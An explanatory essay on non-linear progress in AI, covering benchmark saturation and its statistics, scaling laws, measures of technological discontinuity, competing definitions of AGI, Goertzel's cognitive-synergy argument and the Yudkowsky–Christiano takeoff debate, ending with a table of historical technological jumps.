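# Non-linear progress in AI and the limits of extrapolating from intermediate benchmark results

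## What counts as progress, a plateau or a jump in AI?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is non-linear when a system's abilities improve out of proportion to the effort behind them, or at an uneven pace over time. Years of work may bring little improvement before a single change brings a lot, or a score may climb steeply and then stop. These patterns matter for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, because forecasters have no agreed test of AGI and have to judge how far they can extrapolate from results on narrower tests.

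### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Most of those narrower tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In the simplest case, the tasks are questions with known answers, and the score is the share answered correctly, with no partial credit.

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, so it is subject to chance variation. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score *s* on *n* questions. A model that scores 90% on 400 questions has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A second model that scores 93% has one of 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.0 points. By the usual 95% convention, the gap would have to exceed 3.9 points to count as real, so a 3-point gap is too small.

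As the best models crowd towards the top of a benchmark, the gaps between their scores shrink below this error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level anyone can expect on it. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. A plateau on a chart, meaning a period in which a measure stops rising or rises much more slowly than before, can be either. Models may still be improving after a benchmark is saturated, but the test can no longer measure the improvement. Stagnation may mean that the models really are stuck, though faulty questions can produce the same pattern. The paper gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in which many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks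 that rejected correct solutions.

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the two scores by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then computed an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. The index was at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

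That count of 29 is less certain than it looks. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high whenever the top models score close together, even if their scores are low. Some of the 29 may therefore be stagnant. The count also depends on how much weight the index gives to test size. It uses the square root of the number of questions to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 93% and the fifth best 90% on 400 questions, the index is 0.89 with the square root and 0.10 with the full number. Switching to the full number barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them kept the same grade on a five-step scale.

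Age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, although that difference alone is not statistically significant. The study's explanation is that developers keep optimizing against a fixed target. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Few therefore last long enough to show a long trend, which is one reason researchers have built measures that take longer to saturate, such as the length of task a model can complete or an index that combines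 many benchmarks.

### Compute, loss and logarithmic axes

Benchmarks measure the output of AI development, and training compute is the usual measure of its input. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. The loss is the average error of those predictions, so a lower loss is better.

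Loss is the best-behaved quantity in the field. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, it falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that decline. A simple version is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^*b*,

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, *E* a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and *b* constants that researchers estimate from trained models. The usual explanation for the smoothness is that loss averages over an enormous number of separate predictions, so that a sudden gain on a few of them hardly shows.

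Loss can fall smoothly as compute grows without falling in proportion to it. If the exponent *b* were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained above it.

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis because quantities that grow by multiplication are hard to read on an ordinary chart. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line therefore represents exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In symbols, if *y* = *a*·*g*^*t*, then log *y* = log *a* + *t*·log *g*, which is a straight line with slope log *g*.

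The meaning of a straight line on a chart depends on which axis is logarithmic. If scores are on a linear vertical axis and compute is on a logarithmic horizontal one, a straight line means diminishing returns, because each further ten points requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which takes much more additional compute each time.

Scores on single tasks are less regular than loss. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which language models did badly until they reached a certain size and then improved at sharply, even though their ability to predict each digit had been rising gradually. Researchers dispute whether such "emergent abilities" are real jumps or result from how the tasks are scored.

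### Components, scale and time

The addition example concerns ability plotted against model scale. "Non-linear progress" can also mean ability plotted against the number of working components in a system, or against calendar time. People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings, and progress that is smooth in one sense can be abrupt in another.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the score rises by exactly ten points with every tenfold increase in training compute. For four years the leading developer increases compute in even steps. In the fifth year it opens a far larger data centre and trains a model with a hundred times as much compute.

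| Year | Training compute (year 0 = 1) | Score | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 25.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

All six points lie on a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, but they show a slow climb and then a leap when plotted against date. The leap comes entirely from the developer's spending, so anyone who knew the budget could have predicted it.

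Progress can also jump when plotted against the number of components but rise steadily when plotted against time. Suppose a delivery robot needs a motor, a battery, a map and a camera. With any three of them it delivers nothing, so deliveries plotted against the number of parts stay at zero until the fourth is added, then jump. But suppose the camera arrives last and engineers need ten years to perfect it. If it finds the right door on 10% of trips in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on, deliveries rise evenly over the decade. Even if general intelligence depends on many parts working together, a chart of progress over time need not show a jump.

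### The size of a jump, in years

The size of a jump depends on how fast progress was before it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, therefore measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* estimates the past rate of improvement, works out how many years of progress at that rate the new result represents, and subtracts the years that passed. In its example, a metric that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

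AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. The 20-point leap in the table above is too small to qualify. At 2.5 points a year, it equals eight years of progress, and subtracting the one year that passed leaves a discontinuity of seven years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a catch-up does not count as a discontinuity if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once.

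Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on which past trend one assumes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the group updated until 2020, includes the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship of unprecedented size. The ship came about 400 years early if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. The choice of metric matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but the group found no clear sign that they were ahead in energy per dollar, though its evidence on this was weak.

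Of the 38 trends in the collection, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The group had searched for abrupt cases, so it regards such frequencies as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Two of the cases come from AI, and neither had a discontinuity that large. They are the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that cut the error rate in an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current era of AI. The trend before AlexNet covered only two years of contest results, which is too short a period to infer much about what people should have expected.

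A jump also differs from a bend, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Western European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it, according to AI Impacts. On a logarithmic axis, this growth appears as a straight line followed by a steeper one. A bend can matter more than a jump in a long-range forecast because the bend's effect keeps growing.

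Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress does not work for a new ability, because the metric rises from zero and there is no earlier progress to divide by. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that the first step then counts as infinitely many years. If a system either has AGI or lacks it, the arrival of AGI will be a discontinuity by definition, even if the work that led to it is gradual.

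### The distance to AGI

How near AGI seems depends on the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's more recent principles put less weight on AGI, but definitions based on economic work remain common, and Sarma and colleagues use one.

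*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. According to the paper, the score does not directly predict automation, and a system could meet this definition but fail an economic one, or the reverse.

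*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A score of 57% therefore may not mean that a system is more than half of the way to AGI. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it would fail the standard in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which is parity across the whole profile.

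The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines.

There is the same confusion in current claims about AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

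Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, do not decide between them. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not regard even a saturated score as proof of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's reason, which is that closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out the open-endedness of the real world. To predict a date for AGI from such a score, a forecaster would have to know how much of general intelligence the test leaves out, and whether progress on that part will be as fast as progress on the part the test covers.

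## Can a system with most of its parts in place show almost no ability?

In the 2011 blog post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore hold that a project could have finished most of the work on a general intelligence and still have a system that does almost nothing well. They assume that what each ability contributes depends on the others, whereas a plain average, such as the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, counts each ability independently.

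### Why halfway is harder to test than the finish

Goertzel had already written in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008) that recognizing human-level AGI is not so hard, but judging incremental progress toward it is much subtler. The 2011 post gives examples of tests for human-level AGI, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in a text conversation that it is a person, and a test in which a robot has to get through university under the same grading as the other students. Researchers disagree about which test is best, but they broadly accept that goals of this kind make sense.

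Researchers have no such agreement about a system that is halfway to AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore list four candidate tests: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary-school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each test, some researchers think it captures the core of the AGI problem, while others think someone could "game" it by building a program for that test alone. The only way to find out whether a test can be gamed is for many people to try hard for a long time.

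Perhaps nobody has thought of the right test yet, but Goertzel and Wigmore suggest a reason why there may not be one. They call a property of a system "tricky" if a seemingly small change in how the system is built can make the property appear or vanish. They hypothesize that general intelligence is tricky for any system with limited computing resources.

They concentrate on one source of trickiness, cognitive synergy, which is the idea that human-level AGI depends on several components working together. In their example, a system needs ten critical components. With all ten it has human-level intelligence, with eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. The list of ten is illustrative. There may be many routes to AGI, with different parts or no distinct parts at all, but they expect a similar pattern on each.

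A later paper, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017), gives a reason why a missing part might do so much damage. It defines synergy through "stuckness", calling two processes synergetic if they can help each other when they get stuck. For example, a planning process might be unable to choose between two routes until a memory process recalls which one was blocked last time. Without the memory process, the planner would stop at the first such choice rather than just perform slightly worse.

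Synergy alone would not make testing impossible, because a system with eight of the ten components could still do slightly better than one with six. Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger hypothesis, which they call tricky cognitive synergy: for any task, some program far simpler than any six of the components does the task much better than those six do together. This could be true because a component that must cooperate with many others is harder to build, or necessarily more complicated, than one that works alone. Goertzel and Wigmore say this matches their experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build an AGI from interacting components.

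If the stronger hypothesis is right, a specialized program will outperform an unfinished general one on any single test. In that case, AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, because weak results need not mean that they are on the wrong path. Goertzel and Wigmore compare two-thirds of an AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which may also be of little use.

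Evidence from brain damage supports that comparison only in part. In a comment on the post, Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, wrote that some rare symptoms come from damage to one small area, whereas damage in many different places can impair working memory. Planning also needs several processes at once, so a clinician cannot tell from a patient's failure to plan which process is at fault. Simpler tasks would isolate the fault better, but they are also the easiest for specialized programs to solve.

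### The arithmetic of missing parts

Goertzel and Wigmore give no formula, so as an illustration, suppose that a system's ability is the product of ten factors, each equal to 1 when a part works and 0.1 when it is missing. With *k* parts working, ability is 0.1^(10 − *k*). The table compares this with an additive system, in which each working part adds ten points, and a weakest-link system, in which ability equals the lowest factor.

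| Parts working | Additive | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the product column, the ninth part adds nine points and the tenth adds ninety, even if both took the same amount of work. But every part multiplies ability by ten, so the column is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a team that could measure very low levels of ability could extrapolate from it. Ordinary benchmarks are too coarse to measure those levels. If ability were the chance of answering a question correctly, a system with seven parts would on average get fewer than one of 400 questions right. In the weakest-link column, no choice of axis would show the rise in advance.

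The size of the final jump depends on how much harm a missing part does. If a missing part counted as 0.5 instead of 0.1, eight parts would give 25% and nine would give 50%, so the system would show clear ability before it was complete. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument therefore holds only if a missing part does severe harm, and they don't estimate how much it does.

Real parts also improve gradually. If a system's ability is the product of the qualities of its ten parts, and each part has quality *q*, then its ability is *q*^10, which is 0.1% when *q* is 0.5, 11% when it is 0.8 and 35% when it is 0.9. Ability therefore rises steeply but continuously as *q* approaches 1.

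Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applies this kind of multiplication to production in which workers can make mistakes at any of several tasks, and finds that output rises steeply with their skill. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The value of improving one task depends on the quality of the others. If nine of ten tasks are at a quality of 0.5, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 1 lifts output from 0.1% to 0.2% of the maximum. If the other nine are perfect, the same improvement lifts it from 50% to 100%. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* uses a related idea, that a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output, to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others.

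*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to work. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next. Firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. Indices that add up how exposed each task is to AI will then overstate how many workers lose their jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the gains depend on how those tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as how many there are.

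In these models, steady improvement in the parts can produce uneven gains in the whole system, but the models don't establish that intelligence works this way. There is no agreed list of the parts of a mind, so researchers can't inspect each one as a factory manager can inspect each stage of a production line.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies this multiplication to actual AI scores. One of its measures is the geometric mean of a model's ten ability scores, which is the tenth root of their product. GPT-5 scores 16% on this measure, compared with 58% on the paper's plain average, and GPT-4 scores about zero, compared with 27%. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make the whole product zero, so the paper replaces it with one in a million. The 16% depends on that choice, and using one in a hundred instead would give about 40%.

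The paper also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that improves only on memory storage, where it scores 30%. By the paper's formula, the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, while the plain average would rise only from 58% to 61%. Goertzel and Wigmore had this kind of leap in mind, but here it results from the choice to combine the scores by multiplying them.

The paper supports stricter scoring by comparing its results with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%. The paper's summary measure, which averages over a range of lenient and harsh formulas, gives GPT-5 24%, much closer to those scores than the plain average is. This is weak evidence because it depends on the choice of benchmark. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics, so comparison with a mathematics test could have made the plain average look too low.

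### Replies to the argument

The obvious reply is to use many tests at once. Russell Wallace suggested this in an email discussion that Goertzel copied into the comments. He argued that a general system has to do many different things, so its performance on one task is weak evidence of its overall ability. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tasks. Google DeepMind has recently taken a similar approach to Wallace's. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) introduces a framework based on cognitive abilities and a public contest to build the tests for it.

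Goertzel objected that different ways of weighting the tasks would rank different systems first, and that a collection of specialized programs would have a higher average score than an unfinished AGI. He conceded that a wide range of dissimilar tasks, kept secret from the competitors until the test, might defeat such a collection.

A year later, Goertzel and eleven co-authors proposed a similar test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012). In their contest, a system has to learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. Even so, they considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI "practically impossible" because human general intelligence is so varied. They also declined to rank abilities by difficulty. Some approaches to AGI begin with perception and movement and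 reach language late, while others do the reverse, so a fixed sequence of milestones would favour one approach over another.

Richard Loosemore, another commenter, wanted to see a system's developmental history. He said a coffee-making robot would impress him only if it had learned the skills leading up to that one. Goertzel answered that someone could program in the final skill and have the robot reveal it in stages.

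Loosemore also restated the problem in terms of smoothness. Developers would like a slight improvement in a system's behaviour to require only a slight change in its design. He feared that it might instead require a huge change, perhaps one that nobody could find. Programmers could then adjust a system for years without improving it, a plateau unlike the jumps caused by trickiness, where a small change in design has a large effect on behaviour. He proposed staying close to the design of the human brain, on the theory that evolution had found a range of designs in which small changes bring small improvements.

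Neural networks can avoid the problem in a different way. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, most of which lower the loss slightly, so it works only where small changes have small effects. Developers also don't have to work out by hand how the parts should fit together, which is where the OpenCog team found much of the difficulty.

An anonymous commenter suggested that the measurement problem might apply only to designs like OpenCog, which depend on synergy. Goertzel agreed that people working within one approach can measure their progress if they have confidence in it. But he thought there was still no measure based purely on what a system accomplishes, which an outsider could use without believing in the theory behind it.

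### Can evidence count against it?

If a sound project with eight of its ten parts performs as badly as a hopeless one, outsiders cannot tell them apart from a few years of weak results. If one in twenty AGI projects is on a workable path, and both kinds of project are equally likely to produce weak results, then a project with weak results still has a one in twenty chance of being on a workable path. Goertzel and Wigmore's conclusion is correct on their assumptions, but it gives a funder no reason for optimism. The longer weak results continue, though, the more they count against a project, because a sound one should eventually finish.

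Goertzel expected most AGI programs to perform very poorly on varied tasks that their developers had not seen in advance. Once a program reached a critical level of internal completeness, he expected a large jump in performance, followed by steady progress. A gradual climb from poor to human-level performance on such tasks would contradict this prediction, but continued failure would not, because he did not say how to tell from the outside whether a program had reached the critical level. A jump would not prove the prediction right, since a large enough increase in training compute can also produce one.

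ARC-AGI-3 resembles the test he described. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it with the harness that preserved its reasoning, so one change outside the model had a large effect. But the model was far from helpless without that harness, whereas it should have been helpless if lacking one part were crippling.

Another direct test of synergy is to remove parts. Goertzel's later definition implies that a process should get stuck more often, or for longer, when its partner is switched off. Researchers could check this in an unfinished system and measure whether the system loses closer to a tenth of its ability or nine-tenths.

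The best evidence so far comes from language models, which gave useful results long before anyone claimed that they were AGI. They also cast doubt on Goertzel's reply in the comments to Josh Jordan, who had asked about the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text, as a measure of progress toward AGI. Goertzel wrote that small gains would come from tweaking existing methods, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that progress in between might not be feasible. But compressing text and predicting it are mathematically equivalent problems, and language models learn by predicting text. Their loss has fallen smoothly as compute has grown, while the range of things they can do has widened. An intermediate measure did improve alongside broader ability, even though no one could use it to tell how far away AGI was.

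Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on whether language models lead to AGI. If developers turn them into AGI step by step, then at least one route to AGI produces useful partial results, although cognitive synergy may still prevent such results in systems made of hand-designed modules. If language models stop short of AGI, a defender can say that they were the simpler programs that were always going to outperform an unfinished AGI. That defence is strained, because the hypothesis requires some simpler program for each task, but one language model can write essays, do mathematics and produce software.

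In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) traces many practical weaknesses of language models to gaps in their basic architecture, but allows that the models could form significant parts of an AGI. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he describes them as a knowledge oracle that could plug into a system's main reasoning loop. He says they lack adequate memory, creativity and grounding in observed reality, and he thinks AI researchers already have the ideas to fill these gaps and now have to integrate them. He also says nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI has gained its abilities.

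This is hard to reconcile with the ten-component example. If a language model is one component of an AGI, a single component can already do a great deal. Goertzel also notes in the interview that developers have improved the models by attaching code interpreters, proof checkers and external memory. These additions helped even though the rest of an AGI was missing.

Goertzel still applies the original argument to his own work. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he describes an approach whose big payoff "comes only when all the parts are effectively working together", and says that constantly chasing short-term rewards makes such an approach very hard to pursue. The post seeks partners and capital for his new organization, so he has an interest in persuading readers that modest early results are not a bad sign.

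### The first-step fallacy

The opposite mistake is to take early success as evidence that continued progress will reach the goal. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and assuming that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

The AI of their time offered many examples, and Adams and colleagues describe two later ones. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have needed similar reprogramming before it could work in insurance or a call centre. Adams and colleagues repeat a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general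 intelligence may not be extendable to the others without losing the ones it already meets.

In the ten-part example, Goertzel and Wigmore warn against treating 1% as failure when eight parts are in place, while Dreyfus warns against treating 80% as near success when the last two parts may be impossible to add. Someone who accepts both warnings can dismiss a favoured project's weak results and its rivals' strong ones, and so needs other evidence to choose between them, such as whether new parts can be added.

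The fallacy does not show that any particular obstacle is impassable, and critics have also been wrong to claim that some were. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program then imaginable could translate the sentence "The box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. The comparison with Deep Blue and Watson is also weaker for language models, because users can give them new tasks without reprogramming them. Success on one kind of task is better evidence about the next kind when the same system can attempt both.

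A rising average score is only weak evidence about an ability that has not improved. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale doubled, yet both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Goertzel told Shapira that this is because developers train a model and then freeze its parameters, since continued training tends to make it forget what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. He regards external memory stores as a way of working around this limit, and expects that AGI will need better learning algorithms. If he is right, the doubled average is a poor measure of the distance that remains. The obstacle would prove smaller than he thinks if developers gave an existing model durable memory without changing how it learns.

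## Should a jump be expected when the last missing piece is found?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that AI programmers might lack one key insight for a long time, and that once someone had it, AI might jump from below the human level to far above it without passing through the stages in between. His scenario requires only one bottleneck, as long as it is the last to be overcome, whereas cognitive synergy would make an unfinished system nearly useless whichever part it lacked.

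### Evolution and Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky appeals to two cases in which ability rose abruptly, human evolution and the board game Go. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively. Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate, the economist Robin Hanson, expected AI to advance by accumulating specialized components and knowledge of particular fields.

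The argument from evolution starts from the premise that human and chimpanzee brains probably share most of their design, since their ancestors separated only a few million years ago and evolution changes a limited number of genes in that time. Yet only humans build anything like a nuclear reactor. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, but they turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering too. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a mind can make it capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

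The more recent case is Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui and then, in 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% before the Fan Hui match to 90% after it. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and was superhuman after three days. By Yudkowsky's account, Go programs went in two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. He concluded that an AI does not have to improve itself to make very fast gains, and that a simpler design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary.

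Yudkowsky had not seen this coming, and admits that he lost money betting against such rapid progress. The case therefore shows that jumps happen, but his theory did not predict it. He also concedes that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate as many practice games as it likes. Hanson replied that one capable program with a simple design is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable one has to be. Some of the leap may also have come from resources. Yudkowsky suggests that Google's specialized chips, which other developers could not generally get, may be one reason nobody else could readily build AlphaGo Zero.

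### Slightly worse versions

The best-known case against a late jump comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so if many groups are competing to build AGI, one of them will build a slightly worse system first. That system would already transform the world, raising economic growth and military power almost as much as the full version. The last improvement would then add little to what earlier systems had already done.

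Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, where "takeoff" means the transition to AI far more capable than people. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with a recent rate of roughly 3%, at which output takes 23 years to double. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

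In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of a technology generally come first, but doubted that they come early enough, or do enough, to matter. For example, a reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed before the first one that did, but only an hour before. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.999 others on average, the reaction has practically died out after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it has grown about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in the design determines which happens. By the same reasoning, a system with 19 of the 20 insights behind AGI need not have 95% of AGI's ability.

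Each description fits some technologies. A slightly worse car is nearly as useful as a good one, while a reactor just short of a chain reaction produces almost no power. The dispute is over whether AGI is more like the car or the reactor. Human evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence.

### Why chimpanzees have no science

Christiano's reply to the evolution argument is that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for producing science or technology. Those tasks hardly depend on the abilities that later made humans so powerful. Some simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but selection would have favoured it only weakly, because selection acts mainly on individuals and passing on knowledge helps the group far more than the individual who does it. A quantity that nobody is trying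 to improve can change suddenly when circumstances change. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more evenly.

Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason AI might differ from evolution, but it does not establish that AI progress will be smooth. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the human brain shows that a modest change in design can produce a very large gain in generality.

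In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, Richard Ngo asks whether evolution overlooked something useful or whether culture is worth little to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. One reason to suspect the latter is that small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes down a chain of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals on average. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture valuable quite suddenly. This steep rise wouldn't depend on what evolution selected for, so AI developers could encounter it too.

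Ngo gives a 45% chance that other species lack advanced culture mainly because evolution did not select for it directly, the explanation most favourable to Christiano's view. He gives 40% to culture being of little use to them and 15% to its being too complex for them to acquire. Either of these last two explanations would favour fast progress in AI. Ngo calls all three figures very rough.

He also doubts that people will do much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. The field of AI dismissed neural networks for years after the publication of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). A commenter on Ngo's post objected that even clumsy developers would get steady gains in usefulness as long as they kept choosing the more useful system. Ngo answers that developers often cannot train for what they want, so they train on something easy to measure, such as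 predicting text, and hope that other skills follow. Those other skills are then not selected for directly, just as scientific ability was not in chimpanzees.

One of Ngo's own footnotes may contain the best argument for Christiano's side. An animal has to do everything necessary for its survival, so one severe weakness can cancel its strengths, whereas people can do the parts of a task that an AI system does badly. A language model that retains nothing between conversations is still worth paying for, because the user can supply the background again. With human help, a system's usefulness is closer to the sum of its abilities than to their product, which would be zero if any one ability were zero. Usefulness can therefore rise gradually even if the ability to work alone does not.

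Hanson instead attributed the human leap to a one-time gain from letting knowledge accumulate across generations. A comparable gain may not be available to AI. Although developers train each new model from scratch, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that reusing all the earlier compute would bring a much less sharp improvement, because every leading model uses a multiple of the compute of the one before. If the multiple is four, all the earlier models together used only a third as much compute as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3). Language models also already learn from a large part of recorded human culture.

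### Jumps in other technologies

Forecasters have only one case of evolved general intelligence to argue over, but they can also ask how often technologies jump. AI Impacts gathered historical cases from its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders, to whom it offered bounties. It chose metrics for each case partly by whether it could find historical data. Of the resulting 38 trends, 15 had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 of those 15, the researchers judged that such a jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces these clear cases to ten events.

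| Event | Metric that jumped | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | One engineer's ambition; a commercial failure |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Cable replaced ships, for about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Eight-year delay, mostly for lack of support |
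| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Busy crossing; new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | New physics, a minimum mass, huge spending |
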